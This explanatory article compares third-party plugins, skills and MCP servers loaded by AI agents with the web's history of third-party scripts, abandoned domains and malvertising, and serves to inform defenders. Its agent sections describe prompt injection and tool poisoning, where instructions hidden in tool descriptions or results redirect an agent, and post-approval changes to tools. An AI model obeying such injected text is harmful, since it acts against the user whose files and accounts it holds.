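# Trust in third-party tools and plugins loaded by AI agents, and what the web's history with third-party scripts predicts

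## What websites and agents load from strangers, and what it can do

Most large websites run code that their owners neither wrote nor host. A news site may load a visitor counter from one company, advertisements from a second and a comment box from a third, and the reader's browser runs all of it. AI agents now work similarly. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in several steps, and many of those tools come from people the user has never met. In both systems, someone gives a stranger some of their authority in exchange for a feature they did not have to build.

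### The script tag

A web page can contain programs in the language JavaScript, which the visitor's browser runs. Often the page holds only an address, inside a piece of markup called a script tag, and the browser fetches the program from there. Suppose that the checkout page of an online shop contains these two lines:

```
<script src="/cart.js"></script>
<script src="https://stats.example/count.js"></script>
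```

The first line loads a program from the shop's own server. The second loads a third-party script from a statistics company. A third-party script is JavaScript that a web page loads from a server run by someone other than the site's owner. Once the browser has both files, it treats them alike, so the statistics company's visitor counter can read what customers type into the page's forms, change the price on the screen and send what it has read to a server its author chooses.

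Browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin from reading another origin's data. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as roughly the combination of scheme, host and port, so the "http" and "https" versions of one site count as two origins. Browsers attach a user's login cookies to requests automatically. Without the policy, any malicious site a person visited could therefore read that person's webmail, as the web security company PortSwigger explains in *Same-origin policy (SOP)*.

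The policy does not protect the page from the visitor counter, because a script takes the origin of the page that loads it, whatever server it came from. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a textbook chapter for a computer security course, gives the example of a course website that includes a tracking script from a Google server. The script runs with the origin of the course website. In Barth's account, the page "grants all the privileges it has" to whatever the address returns. An image from another server doesn't get these privileges because it is passive content.

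The shop also can't easily give the counter only part of its authority. Barth warns designers of web features against giving a privilege to only some resources in an origin. Browsers do not isolate resources within an origin, so a resource without the privilege can usually get it from one that has it.

The shop could instead copy the counter's code to its own server. *You Are What You Include* (Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2012) calls this the safest choice, because the developer can inspect the code and controls what visitors receive. But somebody must update the copy by hand, and visitors' browsers must download a file they may already have stored from another site. Copying also fails when the library fetches more code from elsewhere each time it runs, as Google Analytics did. Linking to the provider's copy avoids the manual updates and the extra download, but gives the provider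 complete control over that part of the site.

### One request through an agent

The most widely discussed way for agents to reach outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. The host is the application that the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it carries messages between the user, the model and the servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, logged the messages that one host exchanged with its model.

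Before the user types anything, the host requests a list of tools from each connected server. A sample entry in the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) includes the name "get_weather" and a sentence saying that the tool gets current weather information. That sentence is the tool description, which the server's author writes to tell an agent's model what the tool does and when to call it. The host merges the entries from all its servers into a single list.

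Now the user asks whether it is raining in Leeds. The host sends the model one long text, called the context, which contains the host's standing instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far. The model has no other information about the weather tool. It compares the tool descriptions with the question and produces a call containing the tool's name and "Leeds" as the location. The host passes the call to the server, which runs whatever code its author put behind that name and returns a result. The host adds the result to the context and sends it all to the model again. The model then either answers the user or calls another tool. In a longer task, this cycle may repeat dozens of times.

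A stranger's words therefore enter the context at two points, in the tool's description and in its result. Either can contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. The description is the less obvious risk. It is in the context even when nobody calls the tool, and Li and Gao found that instructions hidden in one server's description could change how the model used the tools of another, harmless server. Researchers call this tool poisoning.

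Hosts differ in what they require before executing a tool call the model has chosen. The Model Context Protocol specification advises that a human should always be able to deny a call, but leaves the interface to each host. Li and Gao examined four popular hosts and found that none checked the model's output themselves before executing the call it named. By default, the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but they also offered an automatic mode. At least one major product has since changed its default. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions of its coding agent Claude Code now start in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

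An agent's context is like a website's page. Scripts from five companies on one page can all reach its contents, just as tool descriptions and results from five servers in one context can all influence what the agent does next. But a browser gives a third-party script its authority by a fixed rule, whereas a model may or may not act on a sentence it reads. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) centre their analysis on this uncertainty: an agent's plan takes shape while it runs, partly from tool outputs, so no test before release can settle what the agent will do with a new input.

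### Where each kind of add-on runs

Whether a bad tool can do much harm depends on whose machine it runs on and whose permissions it holds.

A local MCP server is a program on the user's own computer. The host starts it with a command and exchanges messages with it locally. In its security guidance, the Model Context Protocol project tells hosts to warn users that such servers run with the same privileges as the host, and recommends running them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can read, change or contact. Without a sandbox, a local weather server can open any file that its user can open. A third-party script on a website can do less, because the browser lets it read and change that site's pages but keeps it away from the visitor's disk.

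A remote MCP server runs on its provider's infrastructure, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* describes, and the host reaches it at a web address. It cannot open the user's files by itself, but the user may have signed in to an outside service through it. According to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the permissions of Claude's connectors mirror the user's own access to that service, so a connector to a company's document store can reach whatever the employee can. The server also receives whatever the model puts into a call, which may include the contents of a local file. For that reason, the Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to show users the inputs before sending them.

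A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. One folder might explain how to file expense reports under a company's policy and include a small program that checks the totals. Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, a page for developers, describes three stages of loading. Each skill's name and description enter the context at the start of every run and use about 100 tokens (word fragments). The full instructions load only when a task seems to match, and supporting files load only when the agent requests them. The instructions are text and don't run as code, but they can direct the agent to do anything it is able to do, so Microsoft warns developers to use skills only from trusted sources.

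The risk from a skill's scripts depends as much on the product that loads the skill as on the skill itself. According to the security company Pluto Security, skills in Claude Code have the same privileges as the agent, which gives them access to the whole local file system and the network. The component that Microsoft documented in early 2026 could read a skill's files but could not yet run its scripts, so the same skill was a much smaller risk there.

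A plugin is an installable add-on for an agent that may bundle tools, skills and settings. Where each part runs depends on its type. A Claude Code plugin can add skills, local and remote MCP servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work. Red Hat (2026), in guidance on securing these plugins, points out that their scripts run with the user's full permissions and "with no model in the loop". Even a model that is good at spotting suspicious requests therefore can't refuse the ones these scripts make, because they don't pass through it.

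Marketplaces are registries or stores where users find and install MCP servers, skills or plugins. Some hold the files themselves. Others, as Li and Gao explain, only link to code that developers keep elsewhere, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* invites anyone to create a marketplace, which requires only a code repository with a correctly formatted catalogue file. A listed tool has not necessarily been checked for security. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory against listing criteria, but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server.

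### The inclusion graph

Third-party code and tools can load more code and tools from other third parties. An inclusion graph maps who loads what from whom, including these further loads. A direct dependency is something a page or tool loads itself, while a transitive dependency is something loaded by one of its dependencies.

If the shop's owner also adds an advertising script, the page's markup contains two third-party addresses, one for the visitor counter and one for the advertising company. When the page opens, the advertising script loads a second script from an auction house for ad space, and that script loads a third from a firm that measures whether people look at the ad. If each script inserts the next one directly into the page, they all run with the shop's authority. The shop then has two direct dependencies and two transitive ones, and its owner may never have heard of the last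 two companies. Nikiforakis and colleagues, who mapped such relationships for 10,000 popular sites, define a site's security perimeter as the set of hosts whose compromise would give an attacker control over the code running on the site. An attacker may find it easier to break into the weakest of these hosts than to attack the shop itself.

A programmer might install a plugin for writing release notes. The plugin contains a skill and the address of a remote MCP server that reads the team's issue tracker. It also declares that it needs a second plugin, for formatting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code installs and enables declared dependencies along with the plugin and lists them in its success message. The formatting plugin starts a local MCP server built from a dozen code packages by other authors. After installing one plugin, the programmer depends on perhaps fifteen parties. The project's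 configuration file would not show them all, because plugins can add servers without listing them there.

Parts of this second graph are hard to draw. A browser fetches every script itself, so an investigator with the right tools can watch the whole chain load. But the remote issue-tracker server may pass its data through a translation service or another company's model, and nothing on the programmer's machine would show it. This graph also has a kind of link that the shop's graph lacks. The server returns the text of each issue to the model, so whoever filed the issue can steer the agent without having supplied any code.

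Any such map also goes out of date. A script tag specifies only the address to load from, so the statistics company can replace its counter overnight without touching the shop's page. This is a post-approval change, meaning a change to a tool or script after someone has reviewed or trusted it. Security researchers also call it a rug pull, though the provider may be honest and an intruder may have made the change. The same can happen to agents. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time, and Red Hat notes that when a remote server changes what it returns, no new code enters the user's repository, so the change isn't reviewed there.

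By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but it updates plugins from other marketplaces only when the user asks. Neither setting is clearly safer, because automatic updates can deliver malicious code as well as fixes, and a plugin that never updates keeps its old flaws.

### Who chooses and who is harmed

On the web, the site's owner picks the third parties, and the visitor's browser runs their code. A malicious provider could deface the site, which hurts the owner, but it could also steal the passwords of visitors, who had no say in the choice. Nikiforakis and colleagues judged that six of the ten scripts popular sites included most did nothing directly for the user and served analytics, market research, tracking or advertising.

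With agents, the person who chooses third-party code is more often the person it can harm. A programmer who installs a carelessly written plugin puts their own files and passwords at risk, so they ought to take more care than a site owner takes with other people's. But the overlap is only partial. A plugin can be switched on for everyone who works in a repository, although in Claude Code each colleague must still install it, and an organisation can install plugins that its staff cannot remove. Much of the data an agent can reach also belongs to others, such as customers in a database or correspondents in a mailbox. And a company that builds an agent for the public is in the same position as the shop owner, choosing suppliers whose failures will harm somebody else.

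Websites have loaded scripts from other companies since at least 2001, and there is a long record of what went wrong, what people tried and what they left undone. What does that record lead us to expect of MCP, which is two years old?

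## How websites came to run outside scripts, 2001 to 2019

There is no central record of which websites run whose scripts, so researchers have had to reconstruct this inclusion graph by crawling. They send automated browsers to thousands of sites and log every file each page fetches. Four crawls published between 2012 and 2019 provide most of the evidence on how the graph grew and how well anyone maintained it.

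### The growth of outside scripts

Nikiforakis and colleagues began with the 10,000 most visited sites, as ranked by the web traffic company Alexa. They used the search engine Bing to collect up to 500 pages from each site, 3.3 million in all. Downloading the pages alone would have missed many scripts that other scripts insert, so their crawler ran each page's code as a browser would and recorded every script the page requested.

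Of these sites, 88.45% loaded at least one script from another domain. Most relied on only a few outside hosts, but some relied on far more, up to 295.

For earlier years, the researchers used archive.org, which keeps old copies of web pages. They compared yearly copies of one page per site from 2000 to 2010. In 2001, 24.48% of the sites had added at least one outside script since the previous copy. In 2010, the share was 45.46%.

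The early figures are less reliable because the archive had usable copies from 2001 for only 1,744 of the 10,000 sites, compared with 8,080 for 2010. Sites that were popular in 2001 but later lost their popularity are missing because the list dates from the time of the study. The measure also counts additions but not removals, so a site that replaced one visitor counter with another is counted only as having added one. Still, the 2010 figure is reliable enough to show how fast sites' outside scripts changed. Anyone who listed a popular site's outside scripts that year had almost an even chance of finding a new one a year later.

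After that, the share of sites with outside scripts had little room to rise. *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reported outside scripts on 91.7% of about 71,000 popular sites in May 2016. *The Chain of Implicit Trust* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2019) reported them on 91% of the top 200,000 sites.

More recent figures come from HTTP Archive, which regularly crawls millions of sites, and they count images and fonts as well as scripts. The 2021 edition of *Third Parties*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, reported third-party content on 94.4% of mobile sites. The 2025 edition reported it on at least 90% of pages. The decline may not be real, because some sites now give an outside company's server a name under their own domain, or send visitors' data to it from their own servers, and a crawler then doesn't identify the company as a third party.

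### How well the suppliers looked after their servers

Nikiforakis and colleagues built a maintenance score to find out how often sites relied on badly run servers. They based it on signs an attacker could see from outside. A server earned points for up-to-date software, a valid security certificate, strong encryption, cookies protected from theft, and settings that switch on a browser's own defences. Nobody had measured maintenance on a large scale before, so the researchers had no data for calculating how much each sign should count and set the weights by hand.

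They then found that sites vandals had defaced tended to score lower than others. Of 888 defaced sites, 57% scored 60 or less, compared with 17% of 4,500 randomly chosen sites and only 5 of 141 American banks. PayPal had the highest score, 160.

Well-maintained sites chose better providers. Over 60% of the low-scoring sites included scripts from the worst-scoring providers, compared with less than 12% of the high-scoring sites. Even so, about one in four scripts on the high-scoring sites came from a provider with a low score. The advertising company Criteo, for example, supplied scripts to 117 of the 10,000 sites, including eBay's German site, from a server that accepted weak encryption.

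The score is imprecise. A server that only hands out files may set no cookies, so it earns no points for protecting them. The check against defaced sites also shows only that the score tracks past attacks on websites in general, not attacks that came through a supplier. But the finding that well-secured sites had poorly secured suppliers doesn't depend much on the exact weights. A plausible explanation is that a site owner who wants Criteo's advertisements has to get them from Criteo's servers, even if another company's servers are better run.

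### Abandoned and mistyped addresses

The domain name in a script tag's address is rented. If the owner stops paying, anyone else can register the name, and every page that includes the script will keep requesting it from that address. Nikiforakis and colleagues checked 4,225 less popular domains that supplied scripts and found 56 that were available to register. Of the top 10,000 sites, 47 were still requesting scripts from those domains.

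The researchers registered two of these names and counted the requests for 15 days, answering each with an error page. One name drew 80,466 visits from pages on 24 domains. It had belonged to a platform for creating news feeds, and a site that tracks the price of gold still included the platform's script. The other name drew 4,615 visits. It had belonged to the television network HBO, which let it lapse in July 2010 while its own pages still used it.

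Six of the 56 names were typing errors. Google serves advertising scripts from a domain called googlesyndication, and an Italian online newspaper had left off the final "n". The researchers registered the misspelt name as well, and the browsers of 163,188 different visitors contacted it in 15 days. The newspaper was one of 1,185 domains with the same mistake. Almost half of these were blogs under a Brazilian domain, and the bloggers had apparently copied the faulty code from one another. The researchers traced the error back to at least October 2009. If the researchers had answered with a script instead of an error page, it would have run with the full authority of each page.

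Someone had already exploited a similar mistake. A popular site's script tags also contained a misspelling of the domain for the game World of Warcraft, and according to Google's Safe Browsing service, the misspelled domain was spreading malware in January 2012.

On other pages, the crawl found 133 script tags that pointed to the visitor's own computer, which could never have worked for the public. Developers had probably tested these pages with scripts on their own machines and then published the pages unchanged. On a shared computer, another user could have supplied the missing script.

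Only about one in 200 of the top sites still included a script from one of the 56 names, so this was never the main route for attackers. It's more worrying as a sign of how little attention owners gave to the scripts they included. A missing script may leave no visible gap in the page, so an owner who doesn't routinely check for errors may not notice that a supplier has gone.

### Outdated libraries

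The opposite problem occurs when a site keeps running an old version of a script long after its author has fixed a flaw in it. Many sites build their pages with libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common tasks. The most widely used by far was jQuery, which Lauinger and colleagues found on 83.9% of popular sites. In old versions of jQuery, an attacker could run code through a function that developers used to find an item on the page.

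To measure how common such old versions were, the researchers crawled the front pages of Alexa's top 75,000 sites and of 75,000 random .com sites. They catalogued the releases of 72 libraries and compared scripts from the crawl with 19,099 reference files. Developers often alter a library's file without changing what it does, so the crawler also inspected the running code, where many libraries store their version number.

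Of the popular sites, 37.8% used at least one library version with a publicly known vulnerability. The median site's most outdated library was 1,177 days (more than three years) behind the newest release. The share of sites with a vulnerable library was 21% among the 100 most visited but 32.2% among the top thousand. Financial and government sites did worst, at 52% and 50%, while adult sites did best, at 19%.

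An attacker might not have been able to break into all of the 37.8% of sites, because a site may never use the faulty function. The researchers didn't try to exploit any. But they had systematic vulnerability records for only 11 of the 72 libraries, so they probably missed some flawed versions.

The results also complicate the advice to keep a local copy. Nikiforakis and colleagues had tested two remedies, sandboxing outside scripts and copying them, and thought that inspecting the copies weekly was a reasonable burden. Few site owners seem to have regularly inspected their copies. Among the popular sites, 38.1% of self-hosted jQuery copies were vulnerable, compared with 34.8% of those loaded from elsewhere.

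Third parties brought in some of the old code. On the random ".com" sites, 89% of the jQuery copies associated with advertising, tracking or social media code were vulnerable, about twice the rate for other copies. The difference nearly disappeared on popular sites, perhaps because they dealt with more reputable advertising companies. Of the popular sites that used jQuery, 10.9% loaded two or more versions into the same page, and an owner who updated one might not have known about the others.

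Only 2.8% of the vulnerable popular sites could have fixed all their libraries with minor updates, which normally leave the rest of a site working. The others needed a larger upgrade to at least one library, which might have forced them to rewrite their own code. Some hosting services let a site request the newest release in a series automatically, but only about 1.2% of sites with jQuery did so. Google later withdrew the option from its own service, partly because even neighbouring versions were not always compatible.

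### A few suppliers for almost everyone

In 2017, *Security Challenges in an Increasingly Tangled Web* showed that many websites relied on the same suppliers, rather than being spread across thousands of small companies with a few customers each. Kumar, Ma and colleagues modified the Chromium browser to record which file had triggered each request, and in October 2016 they used it to load the front pages of Alexa's top million sites. About 944,000 loaded successfully. The median site fetched 73 files, 23 of them from other domains.

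Google supplied content to 82% of the sites, Facebook to 34% and Twitter to 11%. AppNexus, an advertising firm, was the only other company whose domains appeared on more than 10% of the sites. Another 185 domains each appeared on between 1% and 5%.

Server ownership was also concentrated. A content delivery network (CDN) hosts files, often shared code libraries, for many websites. The five largest CDNs served content to 60% of the top million sites, and nearly half of all the sites ran scripts from a CDN. Two suppliers that seem unrelated to each other may therefore depend on the same machines.

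Third-party services are still concentrated among a few companies. In HTTP Archive's *2025 Web Almanac* (2025), nine of the ten most common third-party domains belonged to Google, and the tenth was Facebook's. Fonts are a partial exception, because more sites have begun to host their own. The share of desktop sites using Google's font service fell from 57% to about 54% in a year, according to the same report.

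Kumar and colleagues note that the big CDNs are usually well managed, and that few site owners could run a server as securely as Google does. But a dominant supplier can also delay its customers' security improvements. When the web was moving to encrypted connections, browsers blocked unencrypted scripts on encrypted pages, so a site could not switch until all its script suppliers had done so. This held back 28% of the unencrypted sites. A single tracking script from the market research company comScore held back 27% of the top 10,000 sites.

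Suppliers caused only part of the delay. Another 45% of the unencrypted sites could have switched immediately by correcting the addresses in their pages, because everything they loaded was already available over encrypted connections.

Kumar and colleagues visited only front pages, except on 10,000 sites where they also checked five inner pages each. On those sites, the front page alone revealed 87% of the outside domains they found. Visiting a site only once missed more. When they reloaded 1,000 sites every hour for five days, the first visit caught only 57% of the outside domains that eventually appeared.

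### Suppliers that the site never chose

That turnover happens partly because many suppliers are transitive dependencies, which are loaded by other suppliers. Kumar and colleagues found that nearly a third of the top million sites loaded something indirectly, and 9% loaded scripts this way.

Ikram and colleagues used the same crawling method on the top 200,000 sites and found much higher numbers: 49.7% of sites displayed content they had not loaded directly, and 49.5% ran scripts loaded indirectly. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Ikram and colleagues treated every domain other than the site's own as a third party, so a Google script that fetched another file from Google still counted as a chain. Kumar and colleagues tried to exclude loads between servers with the same owner, although some of Facebook's remained in their count. The lower figures from Kumar and colleagues are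 the better guide to how many unfamiliar parties a site loads content from.

About 80% of sites had no chain longer than three levels, counting what the page itself loads as level one. The longest chain, on a Russian news site, had 38 levels because an advertising company and another site kept loading resources from each other. In 2025, HTTP Archive measured a median depth of three and a maximum of 2,285.

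Ikram and colleagues found that the share of files from advertising domains rose with each step along the chain away from the page, from 23.1% at level one to 37.3% at level two and 46.2% at level three. The busiest sites, which have the most advertising space to sell, were also somewhat more likely to have chains.

A site owner who wanted to vet these indirect suppliers would have struggled even to list them. Kumar and colleagues saw the advertising company Casale Media bring in content from 65 other domains, and the three most frequent appeared only 5% to 7% of the time, so an owner who reloaded the page a few times would have missed most of them.

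### Adding up the risk

Even if every supplier is quite safe, a site with many suppliers may not be. Suppose that an intruder has a 0.1% chance of taking over any given host in a year. That figure is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured the real one. The chance that a particular host stays safe is then 99.9%. If the hosts' fates are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each host, and the site is exposed in every other case. For n hosts and a yearly chance p, the probability that at least one falls is:

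1 − (1 − p)^n

Lauinger and colleagues found that the median popular site included scripts from five outside hosts. If the yearly risk per host is 0.1%, that site faces a yearly risk of about 0.5%, and the site with 295 hosts faces about 26%. These results depend heavily on the risk assumed for each host. At 1% per host, the site with 295 hosts would face a yearly risk of about 95%.

The formula assumes that hosts are compromised independently, which is false because a few suppliers run many of them. Several of the 295 hosts may belong to one company or use the same CDN, so a single break-in could compromise them all. If all 295 could only be compromised together, the site's yearly risk would be 0.1% again, not 26%. The true figure lies between the two, depending on how much the hosts share owners and infrastructure.

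Sharing a supplier may therefore lower the risk for one site, but it also exposes many sites to a single compromise. Imagine 1,000 sites with one supplier each, and the same 0.1% chance per supplier. If every site has a different supplier, an average of one site is compromised per year, and a year with more than a handful is very unlikely. If all the sites use the same supplier, the average is still one per year, but all 1,000 are compromised together in one year out of 1,000, on average, and none in the other years. The shared supplier may be better defended than the small ones, but it is also a far more valuable target.

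Ikram and colleagues found a mild case of such an event. They looked up every third-party domain in VirusTotal, a service that combines results from more than 68 security tools, and called a domain suspicious if at least ten tools had flagged it. Suspicious domains made up 1.2% of the total, but 73% of the sites loaded something from at least one of them. The main reason was Google Analytics, which 51 tools had flagged. The researchers found that it had been loading content from a domain known for distributing adware and spyware, though they could not tell why. It had stopped doing so when they checked again in October 2018.

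A VirusTotal flag does not prove that any visitor was harmed, and some tools flag a domain for lesser faults, such as sending private data without encryption. When the researchers counted Google Analytics as harmless, the number of exposed sites fell by 63%, because the sites removed from the count had no other suspicious supplier.

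## Malicious advertising and resold ad space, from 2007

By 2007, security researchers counted advertising among the four main ways of getting malicious content onto popular websites, along with hacked servers, users' posts and third-party widgets. Malvertising means delivering malicious code or redirects through online ads. It suits attackers because anyone with money can try to buy ad space on a large newspaper's site, while breaking into the newspaper's servers is hard.

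### How an ad reaches the page

Suppose that a newspaper wants to sell the strip at the top of its home page. In the trade's terms the newspaper is a publisher, and it signs up with an ad network, a company that matches publishers with advertisers. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, explain, the publisher then puts an ad tag on its page, which is a short piece of HTML or JavaScript. Each time a reader opens the page, this happens:

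1. The tag makes the reader's browser request an ad from the network's server.
2. If the network has a suitable advertiser of its own, it returns that advertiser's ad. Otherwise it can offer the space on an ad exchange, where buyers bid in a quick automatic auction.
3. The winner may be an advertiser, or it may be a second ad network that wants to resell the space.
4. In a resale, the browser receives code or a redirect that sends it to the second network's server, which can return an ad or sell the space again.
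5. The last buyer's server sends the ad, which may contain code as well as a picture.

*The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) describes how ad networks resell ad space to increase their revenue. The reselling network buys the space as an advertiser would, then auctions it as a publisher would.

The newspaper can't see what happens after the first step. The reader's browser sends all the later requests directly to companies the newspaper may have no contract with, and nothing they send back passes through the newspaper's computers. The first network may not see the ad either. According to Li and colleagues, a malicious network further along can deliver an ad straight to the browser without submitting it to the more reputable networks that sold it the space.

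Most ads load in a frame, a separate page embedded in the newspaper's page. The same-origin policy then normally stops the ad's script from reading the newspaper's page, but the script can still redirect the whole browser window or attack flaws in the browser.

### Malicious ads on well-known sites

In September 2009, some readers of the New York Times website saw pop-up windows that falsely warned of a virus and urged them to buy fake antivirus software. SC Media reported that the attackers had posed as an internet phone company and changed their ads over a weekend. An outside vendor handled about half of the site's ads, and the newspaper did not review those itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers pose as internet telephony firm in New York Times ad scam* identified the impersonated company as Vonage, which had advertised on the site before. A consultant at the security company Sophos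 thought those earlier ads had made the newspaper's managers comfortable with the buyer.

Yahoo distributed a malicious ad to European users for about a week around New Year 2014. The ad looked for an unpatched flaw in Java, a programming language that browsers could run through a plugin, and used it to install viruses, including one that criminals often use to steal bank logins. Yahoo said that a hacker had taken over a legitimate advertiser's account and submitted the ad from there (Yadron, 2014, *Newest Hacker Target*, Wall Street Journal). Nobody knows how many people the ad harmed. Zarras and colleagues cite an estimate of 27,000 infections an hour, but it assumes a 9% infection rate.

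In March 2016, attackers used a defunct advertising company's domain to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The domain of BrentsMedia, a small seller of online marketing, had expired on 1 January, and somebody else registered it on 6 March. Within days, popular sites such as answers.com were fetching a file from it as part of their advertising. According to LevelBlue's *Angler Takes Malvertising to New Heights*, the file led to a script of more than 12,000 lines, which searched the visitor's computer for security products. If the script found none, it opened a frame that led to Angler, an exploit kit (a package of attacks on known software flaws). Angler then installed the ransomware.

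The malicious ads came through at least two ad networks. One dealt with the problem within an hour of being told, while the other had not replied by the time the researchers published. That month, Angler also reached visitors to msn.com, nytimes.com and bbc.com. SecurityWeek reported that the malicious ads had passed through networks belonging to Google, AppNexus, AOL and Rubicon.

Nikiforakis and colleagues had found the same abandoned-domain problem in script tags. Here, though, the expired address was somewhere in the advertising chain, so the newspaper or shop could not have fixed the problem by correcting its own page.

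### Tracing the chains

Individual cases don't show how common malvertising was or how much resale contributed to it. Li and colleagues visited the home pages of Alexa's top 90,000 sites every three days from June to September 2011, loading each page several times to collect different ads. They reconstructed the chain of addresses behind each ad and checked every address with two malware scanners, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft Forefront.

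The scanners found malicious addresses in chains from 286 home pages. These chains averaged 8.11 addresses, compared with 3.59 for ad chains in general. Click fraud, in which attackers generate fake ad clicks to collect payment from advertisers, raised the average. Chains used for scams and for attacks on visitors' browsers each averaged between 6.5 and 7 addresses. Some of that length came from redirecting servers that the attackers had added.

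Resale still seems to have mattered. Li and colleagues grouped the malicious chains into 938 distinct routes from domain to domain, and 64% of these went through more than one ad network. DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, appeared on 101 routes but connected directly to a malicious address on only eight. The other 93 went through further networks, probably because somebody had resold the space. A network that checked only its own customers would have missed most of these attacks.

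The researchers then built a detector that examined three consecutive addresses at a time for signs such as a newly registered domain, or two companies that rarely appeared next to each other. By the end of October 2011 it had flagged 617 home pages, slightly more than 1% of the 53,100 sites with ads. The researchers could not confirm about a tenth of these. About two in five involved click fraud, which mainly costs advertisers money.

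Zarras and colleagues counted ads instead of sites and asked which networks had served them. Over three months they collected 673,596 different ads, about 1% of which appeared malicious. That rate is probably too high for the web as a whole, because some of the pages they crawled came from a list of previously malicious pages. Blacklists also accounted for nearly three quarters of the detections, so in most cases the evidence was a domain's reputation, and the researchers had not necessarily seen the ad do anything harmful.

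The share of ads that were malicious varied widely between networks, and at some it was more than a third. Most of the networks that served malicious ads carried little traffic, but one supplied almost 3% of all the ads in the study and a significant share of the malicious ones.

Readers could not avoid malicious ads by staying on popular sites. Across the three groups of sites that the researchers compared, the 10,000 most popular sites showed 76.6% of all ads and 82.3% of the malicious ones, so attackers apparently went wherever they could buy ad space.

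Networks sold the space for harmless ads up to 15 times and for malicious ads up to 30 times, though only 2% of the malicious ads went through more than 15 auctions. In those long chains, popular networks took part in the early auctions, while the last ones usually involved only networks that the researchers had already caught serving malicious ads. Zarras and colleagues suggest that the less reputable exchanges were offered the space after the larger ones had failed to fill it.

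More recent studies measure different kinds of abuse, so they can't show whether the 1% has risen or fallen. There is also no agreed definition of ad malware. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) points out that scanning services don't explain why they flag something, and calls on the web community to settle on a definition.

*Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) examines deceptive advertorials, which are ads that imitate news articles. The ad networks Taboola and Outbrain served most of the ads that led to them, but some came through Google and Microsoft. One ad appeared on 116 news sites for a single test user in the EU. The large networks' filters therefore still miss some deceptive ads, even if those ads carry no malware.

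Sometimes the ad network itself cheats the advertiser. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026), a study of 32,758 Android apps from Chinese app stores, describes networks that counted incidental contact with opening-screen ads as deliberate clicks and charged advertisers for them. After the researchers reported this, one leading network refunded an advertiser 4 million yuan (about $600,000), 18% of the fees the advertiser had paid that network over the period.

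### A clean ad for the reviewer

An ad that comes from an advertiser's server can differ each time a browser requests it. The server can read the visitor's network address, the type of browser and often the page the request came from. Attackers can use this information to send a harmless ad to likely reviewers and a malicious one to their targets, a practice called cloaking.

In one campaign that Li and colleagues traced, the attackers filtered visitors at three points in the chain. The home page of a games site requested an ad through Google and DoubleClick, which passed the browser to a network called adsloader.com. The attackers had set up this network under a name very similar to that of a legitimate ad company. It displayed an ordinary picture and, for some visitors, opened a hidden frame behind it. The frame opened only in Internet Explorer, and never twice for the same network address.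 The next server sent nothing malicious to certain ranges of addresses, including those of Amazon's cloud service, where an automated scanner might run. The last server, a fake virus scanner, attacked only one old version of the browser.

The campaign infected 65 publishers' pages over about two months. Its operators rotated through more than 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting servers and 84 fake scanners. Google Safe Browsing caught four of the redirecting servers and 11 of the fake scanners, but none of the malicious ad networks.

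Checking an ad more often helps only if the reviewer has some chance of seeing the malicious version. Suppose the ad server sends that version to one visitor in 1,000, chosen at random. A reviewer who loads the ad 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of missing it. After 1,000 loads, the chance falls to about 37%. But if the server recognises the reviewer's network address, the reviewer will see a clean ad every time.

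Even a reviewer who sees exactly what readers see can judge an ad only as it is that day. The fake Vonage ads were harmless when they first appeared on the New York Times site. An advertiser who controls the server can change the ad at any time after approval, and attacks through agent tools can be delayed in the same way. A check at submission therefore works best when the network stores the approved ad on its own server and delivers that copy, and much less well when the approved ad is an address or a program that fetches something else later.

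### Scanning, vetting and bans

Ad networks scan ads for malware, check who their advertisers are and ban those who break the rules. Industry executives told Yadron that scanning was slow and expensive, and was getting harder because the code in ads was growing more complicated. One malicious ad passed through 17 web addresses before it went through Rubicon and appeared beside a "Doctor Who" video on a British broadcaster's website. Rubicon said that its automatic scans sometimes missed malicious ads.

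Independent scanners had trouble too. In late 2013, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian accepted an ad from a new advertiser with no listed physical address. Readers soon complained about pop-ups that offered to clean their computers. When VirusTotal tested the program behind the pop-ups the following month, 44 of 47 antivirus products missed it.

Identity checks might have exposed that advertiser, or the buyer who posed as Vonage. They would probably not have stopped the attack on Yahoo, which came from a real advertiser's account. Bans work less well when the attacker can easily return under another name. In the crawl by Li and colleagues, a malicious domain typically stayed active for one to five days, but a campaign could last for months.

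The networks argue that only a small share of all ads are malicious, and that they stop most of the malicious ones. The security company RiskIQ tracked nearly 384,000 malicious ads in 2013, up from 70,000 in 2011, but people close to the large ad companies told Yadron that this was partly because more people were online, and that the companies were also blocking more ads. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* reports that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year, over 99% of them before anyone had seen them. Google also suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. In Australia, 98% of the ads people saw in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity Google had verified, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

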